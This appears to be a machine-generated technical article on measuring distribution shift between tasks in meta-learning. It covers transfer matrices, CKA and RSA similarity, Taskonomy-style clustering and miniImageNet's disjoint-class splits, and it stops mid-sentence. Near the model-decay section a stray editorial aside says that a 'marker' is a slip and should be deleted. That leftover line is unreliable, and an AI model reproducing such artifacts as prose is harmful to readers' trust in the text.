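# Measuring distribution shift between tasks in meta-learning and building out-of-distribution test splits from task clusters

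## Tasks, shift and the tools for measuring it

In meta-learning, a model trains on many separate learning problems, called *tasks*, so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task has its own data and labels. A meta-learner is trained and tested on whole tasks, whereas an ordinary classifier is trained and tested on individual examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes a set-up that "treats entire tasks as training examples". The test score therefore depends heavily on which new tasks the experimenter picks. A good score on tasks that nearly repeat the training tasks shows little about the model's ability to adapt, and a bad score may come from tasks that are too hard for any model. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure how far tasks lie from one another, group the similar ones, and keep a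 whole group out of training for the test.

For example, a program may have to read the handwritten digits of a person whose writing was not in its training data. Each writer is one task. The new writer supplies five labelled samples of every digit, and these fifty images form the *support set*, which the program uses for *adaptation*. The writer's other digits form the *query set*, which serves only to score the adapted program. This is a 10-way 5-shot problem, meaning ten classes with five labelled examples of each. Meta-training uses many writers, each with a support set and a query set. The writers left out of meta-training are the *held-out tasks*.

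Meta-learning methods differ mainly in how they use the support set. Finn and colleagues' model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) searches for starting weights $\theta$ that can be adapted to a task with one or a few gradient steps on its support set. For task $i$, one step gives $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(f_\theta)$. MAML then updates $\theta$ to lower the query loss of the adapted weights $\theta_i'$, which requires differentiating through the gradient step. First-order MAML (FOMAML) drops the second derivatives and applies the gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights directly to the starting weights. This saves computation and memory, but *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that it leaves an irreducible bias in the meta-gradient. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman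 (2018) proposed Reptile, which takes several gradient steps on a task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the resulting weights. Reptile doesn't require splitting the training tasks into support and query examples.

Metric-based methods do not update the weights at test time. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017), a network maps each support image to a point and averages the points of each class into a prototype. A query image takes the class of the nearest prototype. *IPEC* (2026) still uses prototypes and adds to them during testing. Adaptation in the broad sense means either updating a model on the support set or conditioning it on that set, so it covers both families.

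Meta-learning involves distributions at two levels, which are easy to confuse. Each task has a distribution of examples, such as the digits that one person writes, and the tasks themselves come from a *task distribution*. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) define a task $\mathcal{T}$ as a distribution over pairs $(S, Q)$ of support and query sets. They write $\mathbb{P}_{tr}(\mathcal{T})$ for the distribution of training tasks and $\mathbb{P}_{te}(\mathcal{T})$ for that of test tasks. A test is in-distribution if $\mathbb{P}_{tr} = \mathbb{P}_{te}$ and out-of-distribution if $\mathbb{P}_{tr} \neq \mathbb{P}_{te}$.

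A held-out task is out-of-distribution only if it comes from a different distribution than the training tasks. If an experimenter shuffles all the writers and sets some aside for testing, the test writers are new to the program but come from the same population. If the program trains on office workers and is tested on seven-year-olds, the two distributions differ. Setlur and colleagues argue that the standard image benchmarks are also out-of-distribution, because their test classes never overlap with their training classes. The definition gives only a yes or a no, and doesn't measure how far apart the two distributions are or whether the distance affects a model.

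### What can shift between two tasks

The textbook analysis of a pair of tasks factors the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. If one person's digits slant and another's stand upright, the inputs differ, which is usually called covariate shift. The same input can also have different labels. For example, some Europeans write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and an American might use almost the same shape for a 7. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) calls a change in $p(y \mid x)$ concept shift and cites earlier work that found it to be the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real datasets.

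A drop in performance splits along the same line. 

(The marker just above is a slip of mine and should be deleted; the section continues here.)

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the change in a model's average loss $\ell$ between a source task 0 and a target task 1 as

$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0],$$

where $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ stand for the expected loss at a given input under the labelling of each task. The bracket is the part due to changed inputs, and the last term is the part due to changed labels. Suppose a digit reader errs on 5% of tidy digits and 25% of scrawled ones. A writer with 80% tidy digits gives an error of 9%. A writer with half tidy and half scrawled digits gives 15%, so changed inputs cost 6 points. If this second writer also uses some shapes for different digits, and the error on scrawled digits rises to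 35%, the total reaches 20%, and changed labels account for the other 5 points.

The split is limited because comparing $p(y \mid x)$ across two distributions makes sense only for inputs that occur in both, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out. When two tasks share hardly any inputs, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the labelling rule changed.

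A shift of either kind may not matter to a given model. Work on monitoring deployed models has long made this distinction. *Failing Loudly* (2018) separated malignant shifts, which damage predictions, from benign ones, and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argued that alarms should ignore benign shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same criterion for harm, an excessive rise in the model's expected loss, so whether a shift is harmful depends on the model. For example, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) says that rotated images should not count as shifted for a model that has learned to disregard rotation. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a detector for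 models that take the support set as a prompt and never update their weights. They report that its signal grows with the harm a shift does, not with its size.

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) apply this idea to meta-learning in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*. They use *model-relevant shift* to mean a difference between tasks that changes how well a given model performs or adapts. Because this includes adaptation, it covers more than harm to a fixed model, and the size of the shift depends on how one tests the model.

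### Three kinds of transfer score

The simplest test is to train a model on task $u$ and run it, unchanged, on task $v$. With $T$ tasks this gives a $T \times T$ table, the *cross-task accuracy matrix*, whose entry $(u, v)$ is the accuracy on task $v$ of the model trained on task $u$. The diagonal holds each task's *own-task accuracy*, measured on held-out examples. Filling in all $T^2$ entries takes only $T$ training runs, but the tasks must share a label set, because a classifier of dog breeds, for example, has no output for "lorry".

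Another score avoids this problem by training a small classifier, called a readout. The experimenter freezes the network trained on $u$, records its *representation* of each input from $v$ (the vector of activations in a chosen layer), and trains the readout, often a linear one, to predict the labels of $v$ from those vectors. The result measures whether a simple rule can predict the labels from the frozen network's representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used such readouts within a single task, fitting a logistic regression to each layer of an image network to find where extra depth stopped helping.

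The score closest to the purpose of meta-learning is accuracy after few-shot adaptation, where the model adapts on the support set of $v$ and is tested on the query set of $v$. This takes more compute because every pair of tasks requires its own adaptation run, preferably repeated over several random support sets. The score also depends on the adaptation method, the number of examples and the number of gradient steps.

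These scores can disagree badly about the same pair of tasks. For example, two tasks might have identical inputs and opposite labels, so that examples labelled "signal" in one are labelled "noise" in the other. By direct test, a model with 95% accuracy on one scores 5% on the other, which puts the tasks about as far apart as they can get. But a readout needs only a sign flip to fit the second task, and a prototypical network needs even less adjustment, because it computes its prototypes from the new support set, with the new labels.

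Nichol and colleagues give an example with real networks in which each task is a sine wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a random phase. The network has to predict the whole curve from a few sampled points. Averaged over all phases, the waves cancel, so a network trained on all tasks at once, without adaptation, does best by outputting zero everywhere. The starting weights that MAML and Reptile find also output roughly zero. On a wave of amplitude 4, a direct test of either would show a mean squared error of around 8 (half the squared amplitude), no better than the network trained without adaptation. Yet after 32 gradient steps on ten points, the Reptile network follows the curve closely, even away from the sampled points. The adaptation score depends on how easily a few examples can correct the initial outputs, which the direct test does not measure.

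The opposite disagreement is also possible. Snell and colleagues warn that naively retraining a model on a few new examples would severely overfit. A model that did well on the new task before retraining could therefore do worse afterwards.

### Comparing representations with CKA

Transfer scores all need labels for task $v$. Representation similarity does not: it compares what two networks do internally with the same inputs. The index that recurs most in this field is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, in the form that Kornblith and colleagues gave it. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network's chosen layer, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network, with the rows in the same order. Subtract from each column its mean. Then

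$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The numerator, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, compares the units of the two networks, and it equals the inner product of two matrices that compare inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first network's representation, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices after centring, with a range from 0 to 1. Representation similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, is similar but correlates matrices of pairwise distances.

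CKA depends only on relations between inputs, so it ignores overall scale and any rotation of the activation space, including a reordering of the units. It is sensitive to uneven stretching, because the directions in which activations vary most generally dominate the score. Suppose four inputs produce the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in a network with two units, and 1, 1, −1, −1 in a network with one. The numerator is 16 and the norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{32}$ and 4, so CKA is about 0.71. Rotating or doubling all of the first network's activations leaves CKA unchanged. Tripling only its second unit's activations lowers CKA to 0.11, although a linear readout could still extract the same information.

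Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose an index that does not ignore every invertible linear map. They proved that an index that does will give the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also trained ten copies of an image network from different random starts and tested whether each index could match a layer to its counterpart in another copy. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older index that ignores invertible linear maps.

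That check concerns networks trained on one task. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and found that the early layers were similar but the later ones were not. How far apart two tasks look therefore depends partly on which layer the experimenter picks. Myren and colleagues print the CKA formula with both norms in the denominator squared, which would make the score depend on overall scale. This is probably a misprint, since they also give the score a fixed range. A high CKA also does not guarantee good transfer, so the index needs checking against actual accuracies.

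### From distances to groups of tasks

An accuracy matrix or a table of CKA scores can give a distance for every pair of tasks, for instance 100 minus the percentage similarity. Agglomerative clustering then uses these distances to group the tasks. It starts with each task in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups and recomputes the distances from the merged group to the others until one group remains.

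Once groups contain several tasks, clustering needs a rule for measuring the distance between two groups, called the *linkage*. Single linkage takes the smallest distance between any member of one group and any member of the other, complete linkage takes the largest, and average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs. Ward's linkage merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared spread within groups. It assumes Euclidean distances, and distances computed as 100 minus a similarity score may not be Euclidean. The choice of linkage hardly matters when groups are clearly separated, but if the tasks are spread out without gaps, different linkages can produce quite different groups from the same distances.

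The *dendrogram* is a tree that records these merges, and the height of each join is the distance at which it happened. Cutting the tree horizontally gives clusters, which are fewer and larger the higher the cut. No rule fixes the height. A long vertical stretch without merges is a reason to cut there, but an experimenter building an *out-of-distribution split* also needs enough test tasks to average over and enough training tasks to learn from. The algorithm produces a tree from any table of distances, even random numbers, so the tree is not evidence that the tasks form groups.

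### Four tasks worked through

The matrix below shows invented cross-task accuracies, in per cent, for four tasks that share a label set. Rows are training tasks and columns are test tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 70 | 68 |
| B | 85 | 91 | 72 | 69 |
| C | 69 | 71 | 88 | 84 |
| D | 67 | 70 | 83 | 89 |

The matrix is not symmetric. For example, the model from A scores 86 on B, but the model from B scores 85 on A. Clustering needs one number per pair, and averaging the two directions gives 85.5 for A and B, 83.5 for C and D, 71.5 for B and C, 69.5 for A and C, 69.5 for B and D, and 67.5 for A and D. Averaging does little harm here, but it would hide the difference if transfer worked well in one direction and failed in the other.

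Subtracting the values from 100 gives distances. A and B are closest, at 14.5, and merge first. C and D merge next, at 16.5. Under average linkage, the two groups then join at 30.5, the mean of 28.5, 30.5, 30.5 and 32.5. Single linkage would put the last join at 28.5 and complete linkage would put it at 32.5, but the tree would have the same structure. Cutting the tree at 20, for example, gives the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}. The first is used for training and the second for testing.

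Models trained on A and B have an average accuracy of (70 + 68 + 72 + 69) / 4 = 69.75 when tested on C and D. This could reflect distribution shift, or C and D could be hard tasks. Models trained on C and D score 88 and 89 on their own tasks, an average of 88.5, so the gap of 18.75 points comes from training on different tasks. If the own-task accuracies had been 72, the same 69.75 would have indicated difficult tasks and almost no shift.

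To measure the effect of a shift, the test data should stay fixed while the training data varies. Comparing 69.75 with the 90.5 that A and B average on themselves changes the test data too, and 2 points of the resulting 20.75-point gap reflect only that C and D are slightly harder. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, gives the example of detecting wheat heads, which is harder where the plants grow densely. A detector trained in Europe may therefore do worse on North American fields even if the shift itself causes no errors. None of the *WILDS* datasets had enough data from the test side to train a matching model on that alone, so the comparison model for wheat was trained on a mixture of both sides. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without the test regions. In a collection of tasks, the diagonal of the matrix already contains the ideal comparison,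 provided that all tasks have training sets of similar size.

Transfer between C and D shows that most of the drop of about 19 points comes from moving between clusters, not from changing tasks alone. The model from C scores 84 on D and the model from D scores 83 on C, an average of 83.5. The average score therefore falls by 5 points when a model moves to another task in its cluster, and by a further 13.75 when it moves to a task in the other cluster.

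The same accuracies were used to form the clusters and to measure the extra loss in accuracy across them, so that loss is not independent evidence for the clusters. Clustering puts high-scoring pairs together, so transfer would look somewhat better within clusters than across them even if the scores were pure noise. Retraining the models from new random starts and scoring them on fresh examples would give a fairer check. The matrix also only measures transfer without any adaptation, so it doesn't show whether a model from A that scores 70 on C would reach 87 after five labelled examples of each class or stay near 70.

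## A transfer matrix and a tree for twenty-six vision tasks

The four-task matrix above required a shared label set, which many collections of tasks lack. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) avoided this requirement in *Taskonomy* by using trained readouts. Their matrix of transfers between 26 vision tasks is an early large example of its kind, and they clustered it into a tree.

The tasks include edge detection, which needs little more than a simple filter, depth estimation, and object and scene classification. All of them use the same 4 million photographs, taken inside about 600 buildings. Zamir and colleagues computed many of the labels, such as depth, from 3D models of the buildings. For objects and scenes, they used the outputs of existing networks as labels.

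Every task uses the same images, so $p(x)$ stays fixed and only $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Poor transfer between two tasks therefore can't come from unfamiliar images. In most meta-learning benchmarks, you can't separate the effect of a change in $p(x)$ from that of a change in $p(y \mid x)$, because each new writer, set of animal classes or language brings its own inputs. But the matrix doesn't measure the effect of changed inputs, which are a large part of the shift in those benchmarks.

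### A small readout on a frozen encoder

For each task, Zamir and colleagues trained a network with two parts. An encoder turns the image into a representation, and a decoder turns the representation into the output. The encoders all have the same architecture, a 50-layer image network. To measure transfer from a source task $s$ to a target task $t$, they froze the encoder $E_s$, discarded its decoder and trained a new readout:

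$$D_{s \to t} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[L_t\big(D_\theta(E_s(I)),\, f_t(I)\big)\big],$$

where $I$ is an image, $f_t(I)$ is the correct output for the target task and $L_t$ is that task's loss. The readout has only two convolutional layers. It trained on at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the task networks. The images for the task networks, the readouts and the final scores came from separate sets of buildings.

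The readout has to be small because a representation can contain information in a form that is hard to use. The raw image contains everything that any network could compute from it, so it would be the best source for every target if only content mattered. A small readout trained on little data does well only if the encoder has already put most of the information the target needs into a usable form. A large readout with plenty of data could learn much of the target task by itself, which would make the sources look alike. Zamir and colleagues found that the margins between sources shrank as the readouts received more labelled images.

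They also built a version of the matrix with 1,000 images per readout. Even that is far more images than a typical few-shot support set contains, so the matrix measures ordinary transfer learning, not few-shot adaptation.

Four of the tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from the images, served only as sources. This left 22 targets with 25 possible sources each, or 550 pairs. Zamir and colleagues also trained readouts on several encoders at once, which brought the total to about 3,000 readouts and 47,886 GPU hours. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) points out that adding one task means computing transfer on all the previous ones.

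### Turning losses into comparable scores

The raw losses are not comparable across targets because errors in depth and scene classification have different units. Rescaling each target's losses to run from 0 to 1 would not fix this, because output quality need not improve at the same rate as the loss falls. Zamir and colleagues therefore compared every pair of sources for each target on each test image, and recorded only the share of images on which one source had the lower loss.

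Suppose that a target has three sources, A, B and C. A beats B on 75% of the images, B beats C on 75%, and A beats C on 80%. Dividing each share by its opposite (75/25 = 3, for example) gives the ratio matrix

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 4 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 3 \\ 1/4 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Zamir and colleagues clipped the shares to between 0.001 and 0.999 before dividing, so a source that wins every time gets a ratio of 999 instead of infinity.

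The three comparisons are slightly inconsistent, because if A is three times as good as B and B is three times as good as C, A should be nine times as good as C, but the direct comparison gives four. The principal eigenvector of $W'$, the one with the largest eigenvalue, gives scores that compromise between the comparisons. It can be found by starting with equal scores for A, B and C, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling them to sum to 1, and repeating. The scores are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.11 after one round and soon settle at 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, so A scores about 5.2 times as much as C. This method comes from operations research, where it is used to rank options from pairwise comparisons. Stacking the vectors for all targets gives the affinity matrix $P$.

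This removes differences in difficulty between targets, but also the size of the benefit. The scores for each target always sum to 1, so A would still get 0.61 if all three sources were nearly useless. The margin of each win is also lost. Zamir and colleagues therefore also compared the results with two fixed baselines, a network trained from scratch on the readout's own data and a fully supervised network trained on 120,000 images. When they treated some tasks as new, the best combinations of sources usually lost to the fully supervised network but often beat it on around 40% of images, where 50% would be parity.

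### What the tree groups together

The four-task example clustered tasks by how well they transferred to each other, whereas Zamir and colleagues clustered them by how they transfer to all the others. Each column of $P$ lists how much one source task helps each target, and they used these columns as the tasks' coordinates for agglomerative clustering. Two tasks are close together if they help the same targets to a similar degree, whether or not they help each other.

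The tree had four main groups: 2D tasks; 3D tasks, such as estimating surface normals (the direction each surface faces); geometric tasks with only a few output numbers, such as locating vanishing points; and semantic tasks, such as scene classification. A vision researcher would have guessed roughly the same groups, which is reassuring.

The better evidence is for the transfer scores used to build the tree. Zamir and colleagues ranked the sources for scene and object classification, then tested the same encoders on two outside datasets. The rank correlations were 0.857 on MIT Places (scenes) and 0.823 on ImageNet (objects). The researchers had restricted both datasets to classes likely to occur in their buildings, such as home and work interiors or furniture, so the new photographs showed mostly familiar kinds of surroundings. The results also barely changed when they varied the readouts'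 training data 16-fold and the size of the networks fourfold.

Zamir and colleagues used the matrix to reduce labelling, not to build test splits. By choosing which tasks to train in full and which to learn by transfer, they cut the labelled data needed for ten tasks by about two thirds with nearly the same performance. Their tree groups tasks by how well they transfer to other tasks, but a meta-learning split depends on how much the training tasks help with the held-out ones. Clustering the rows of $P$, which list how much each target gains from every source, would suit such a split better.

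### Replacing transfer training with RSA

A year later, Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, tried to recover the same structure without training any readouts. They passed the same 500 images through the published networks for 20 of the tasks. For each network, they computed the distance between every pair of images as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two representations, which gives 124,750 distances. The similarity of two tasks is the Spearman correlation between their networks' lists of distances, which depends only on the order of the distances within each list.

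With three images, for example, one network might give the distances 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three pairs. A second network that gives 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 puts the pairs in the same order, so the similarity is 1. If the second network gave 0.5, 0.2 and 1.1 instead, the two closest pairs would swap ranks and the similarity would fall to 0.5.

In the first block of the encoders, almost all tasks looked alike, much as Kornblith and colleagues had found for the early layers of networks trained on two photograph collections. The 2D, 3D and semantic groups appeared clearly only in the encoder's final output, which Dwivedi and Roig used for their main results. When they computed the distances from the labels, without a network, the tasks clustered by output format instead of by type.

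The table of RSA scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the similarities from Zamir and colleagues. The two trees mostly agreed, although RSA grouped room layout with the 3D tasks and the original tree grouped it with vanishing points. The RSA scores agreed more closely with measured transfer, with an average correlation of 0.70 (Pearson) or 0.76 (Spearman) over the 17 tasks with available transfer scores. The source that RSA ranked first was the best one for 7 of the 17 tasks, among the best three for 14 and among the best five for 16.

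A random choice among the 16 other tasks would land in the top five for only about 5 of the 17 tasks, so RSA carries information about transfer. But the tasks fall into a few strong groups, and choosing any member of the right group would also often land in the top five. Choosing the exact best source is a harder test of whether RSA can rank sources within a group, and RSA did this for 7 tasks, compared with the one expected by chance.

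RSA needs a network trained on the target task, and training it takes labels, but Dwivedi and Roig showed that a poor network is enough. They trained small networks on about 10,000 images from a single building, and the resulting similarity rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with those from the full-sized networks.

Their last test used a new dataset, Pascal VOC, in which the task is semantic segmentation, or assigning each pixel to a class such as "person" or "background". They initialised a network with each encoder in turn and fine-tuned it on the new images. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap. The table lists some of the sources, ordered by RSA similarity to a small network trained on Pascal VOC.

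| Task used to initialise the network | mIoU on Pascal VOC (%) |
|---|---|
| Object classification | 64.92 |
| Scene classification | 65.29 |
| Occlusion edges | 64.96 |
| Semantic segmentation | 64.87 |
| Autoencoding | 59.01 |
| Vanishing points | 58.91 |
| None (random weights) | 60.83 |

The encoder trained on semantic segmentation was not the best source for semantic segmentation. Dwivedi and Roig suggest that this is because the two image collections differ, and RSA had correctly ranked three other tasks above it. But the top four scores lie within 0.42 points of one another, so retraining could easily reorder them. The table does support the conclusions that training on the same kind of task gave no visible advantage and that RSA separated four useful sources from two that did worse than random weights. Because the images changed along with the task, this experiment no longer isolates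 the effect of the task from that of the images.

### When transfer works better in one direction

Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to normals, even though one can compute normals from a depth map by comparing the distances it gives for neighbouring points. The scores for the two targets come from separate tournaments, so the result presumably means that normals did better against the other sources for depth than depth did against the other sources for normals.

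RSA gives this pair a single number, so it cannot express the difference. It would predict the same difficulty for a test split whether a model trains on depth and is tested on normals or the reverse. Dwivedi and Roig acknowledge the symmetry but argue that it doesn't affect rankings, since each target's sources are compared only with one another.

A symmetric table can rank the sources differently for each target, but it cannot produce every set of rankings. Suppose Y is the best source for X, Z is the best for Y, and X is the best for Z. If XY is the similarity between X and Y, a symmetric table would need XY to be greater than XZ, XZ greater than YZ, and YZ greater than XY, which is impossible. The correlations of 0.70 and 0.76 suggest that symmetry introduces limited error on these tasks, though they don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from it.

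Daroya, Sun and Maji (2024), in *TASK2BOX*, represent direction by giving each task a box instead of a point. The boxes have axis-aligned sides and can have two or more dimensions. The score from box $z_i$ to box $z_j$ is the share of $z_i$ that lies inside $z_j$:

$$d(z_i, z_j) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(z_i \cap z_j)}{\mathrm{vol}(z_i)}.$$

In their example, the box for the dog family lies inside the box for mammals, which is ten times larger, so the score is 1 from dogs to mammals and 0.1 from mammals to dogs. For transfer, $z_i$ is the target and $z_j$ the source, so a good source has a large box that covers the target's. If the box for normals had a volume of 6, the box for depth a volume of 2 and their overlap a volume of 1.8, the score would be 0.9 for transfer from normals to depth and 0.3 for the reverse.

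A small network places each task's box using 15 yes-or-no answers about the task, such as whether it requires 3D knowledge. Daroya and colleagues trained the network to make the overlaps between boxes match the affinities from Taskonomy, so it needs measured transfers for training. For held-out pairs whose tasks had both appeared in other pairs during training, the predicted and measured affinities had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with two-dimensional boxes and 0.94 with five-dimensional ones. Training on only half of the pairs lowered these correlations to 0.82 and 0.92, so the method could avoid much of the measuring.

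For entirely new tasks, the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the number of dimensions, with standard deviations above 0.2. A plain linear model with the same inputs reached 0.40. Each test had only three new tasks, so these figures are very uncertain, but they give little reason to trust the boxes for an unmeasured task.

The geometry also restricts which asymmetries are possible. The scores for both directions have the same overlap in the numerator, so their ratio depends only on the ratio of the two boxes' volumes. Transfer must therefore work better from the larger box to the smaller one. No set of box sizes could reproduce a cycle in which X transfers better to Y than Y to X, Y better to Z than the reverse, and Z better to X than the reverse.

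### Predicting transfer in newer models

Vision-language models make the direct test possible again because they take images and text and answer in text. A model fine-tuned to count objects can attempt a question about depth without a new readout. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-VL on each of 13 perception tasks and tested every version on all the tasks. The tasks come from different datasets, so the images vary with the task, unlike in Taskonomy.

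They normalised the results by dividing the gain on a target by the room for improvement:

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(M_i, j) - \mathrm{Acc}(M, j)}{U_j - \mathrm{Acc}(M, j)},$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M_i$ is the model fine-tuned on task $i$, and $U_j$ is the highest attainable accuracy on task $j$. With a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% scores 0.60, whereas a rise from 40% to 50% scores only 0.18. Unlike the eigenvector method, this keeps the size of the effect and shows when fine-tuning on one task harms another. But it exaggerates losses near the ceiling. Sachdeva and colleagues give the example of a drop from 98% to 97% with a ceiling of 99% and print a score of −0.50, although their formula gives −1. A ceiling of 100%, which they used in their experiments, would give −0.50. A drop from 98% to 88% would then score −5, so a few tasks near the ceiling could dominate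 an average of the losses.

The matrix also distinguishes how much a task transfers to other tasks from how much other tasks transfer to it. On average, both were highest for low-level tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. Positive transfer grew with model size, while negative transfer showed no consistent trend.

Filling in such a matrix still takes a fine-tuning run for every task, so researchers keep looking for predictors that need less compute. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) lists RSA among the measures based on representations, along with Task2Vec, which turns each task into a vector. Scores that compare whole representations have done less well in recent comparisons. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) tested whether similarity scores could predict how well a merged model would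 work, using 392 merges of image classifiers fine-tuned on different tasks. The share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common correlated at 0.67 with merge quality, whereas CKA reached only 0.25. Merging averages the weights of two networks, which is a different test from training a readout, so the low figure for CKA may not carry over to readouts.

CKA did even worse in a study of transfer between languages. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) fine-tuned three language models on one African language and tested them, without further training, on another. Their 816 runs covered 12 languages and three text tasks. CKA between the languages' representations of translated sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.10 with the transfer results. A score called the cosine gap, which measures how much closer a sentence lies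 to its translation than to other sentences, reached 0.41.

CKA's invariances probably explain part of this. A classifier trained on Swahili and applied directly to Zulu works only if Zulu sentences lie in the same place as their Swahili translations. Rotating or shifting the whole representation could ruin that classifier but would leave CKA unchanged. A trained readout could undo both changes, so CKA and RSA are better suited to predicting transfer with a readout than without one.

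Idris and colleagues also found that the cosine gap has to be compared within one model. For named-entity recognition (finding names of people and places, for instance), the gap's correlation with transfer was between 0.37 and 0.60 in each of the three models. When they pooled the models, the correlation fell to −0.18, because the model with the largest average gap also had the lowest average score.

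The widest comparison of transferability scores is *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 scores in over 42,000 transfer experiments on 16 image datasets. No established score did well throughout. The best predictor was a method close to the original readout, which needs labels but no training. It takes the source network's representations of the target's labelled images, hides a fifth of the labels, and guesses each hidden label from the 200 nearest images among the rest.

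Sorkhei and colleagues also tested scores that measure only the distance between two image collections. When both the images and the task changed, most of these scores predicted how much a network would gain over training from scratch. But they did not predict its final accuracy, and were even negatively correlated with it. A target's distance from the source does not determine how hard the target task is.

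## Why disjoint image classes already make a shifted test

Most few-shot image benchmarks separate training tasks from test tasks by never using the same class in both, without measuring any distances. The widely used miniImageNet has 100 classes of photographs from the larger ImageNet collection. Training tasks use 64 classes, validation tasks 16 and test tasks 20. To make a 5-way task, the experimenter picks five classes from one of these groups and a few images of each. If each ordering of the five classes counts as a separate task, the 64 training classes alone give about 915 million tasks.

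miniImageNet's classes went into the three groups at random, so one might expect its training and test tasks to follow the same distribution. Setlur and colleagues, who count such benchmarks as out-of-distribution, have a proof that they don't.

### Splitting classes is not splitting tasks

For an ordinary classifier, a random split of the images gives training and test images from the same distribution. Setlur and colleagues point out that the equivalent in meta-learning is a random split of tasks. In these benchmarks, a task amounts to a tuple of classes. A random split of the tuples would put a class such as beagles in both training and test tasks, but miniImageNet's training and test tasks never share a class.

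The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the training and test tasks are independent draws from a single distribution over tuples of $n$ classes, and that this distribution covers $L$ classes in total. The $N$ training tasks then contain $nN$ classes, counting repeats.

If $L$ is small compared with $nN$, the training tasks will cover most of the classes, and so will the test tasks if there are enough of them. Two sets that each contain more than half of the classes must overlap. Setlur and colleagues show that the probability of no overlap is at most

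$$4\left(1 - \frac{\gamma n}{L}\right)^{\min(N_{tr},\, N_{te})},$$

where $N_{tr}$ and $N_{te}$ are the numbers of training and test tasks. The constant $\gamma$ allows for rare classes and equals 1 when all classes are equally likely. With 100 equally likely classes, 5-way tasks and at least 600 tasks on each side, the bound is below one in a trillion.

If $L$ is at least $nN$, the test tasks could avoid the training classes more easily, but the training tasks would contain far too many classes. A thousand 5-way tasks drawn from 5,000 equally likely classes would include about 3,160 different ones. miniImageNet's training tasks include only 64, although a training run uses many more than a thousand tasks. Intermediate values of $L$ have the same problem. A thousand tasks drawn from 1,000 classes would include about 993 of them. The training tasks can include as few as 64 classes only if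 the distribution covers hardly any others, and then the test tasks would use the same 64.

### Treating classes as the sampled unit

The proof shows that the tasks can't be both independent and identically distributed, but either property could fail. Suppose 64 of the 100 classes are randomly assigned to training and 20 to testing. Before the split is drawn, any five classes are as likely to make up a given test task as a given training task, so a single training task has the same distribution as a single test task. But the training tasks are not independent, because they all draw on the same 64 classes. The training and test distributions differ only once the split is fixed.

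If classes are the sampled unit, miniImageNet has 64 training examples and 20 test examples, and the test matches the training. Some theoretical work starts from this assumption. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, studied networks that train as ordinary classifiers and then serve as the representation for new classes. In their analysis, the old and new classes come from the same distribution over classes. They measure how well a representation $f$ separates two classes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ by

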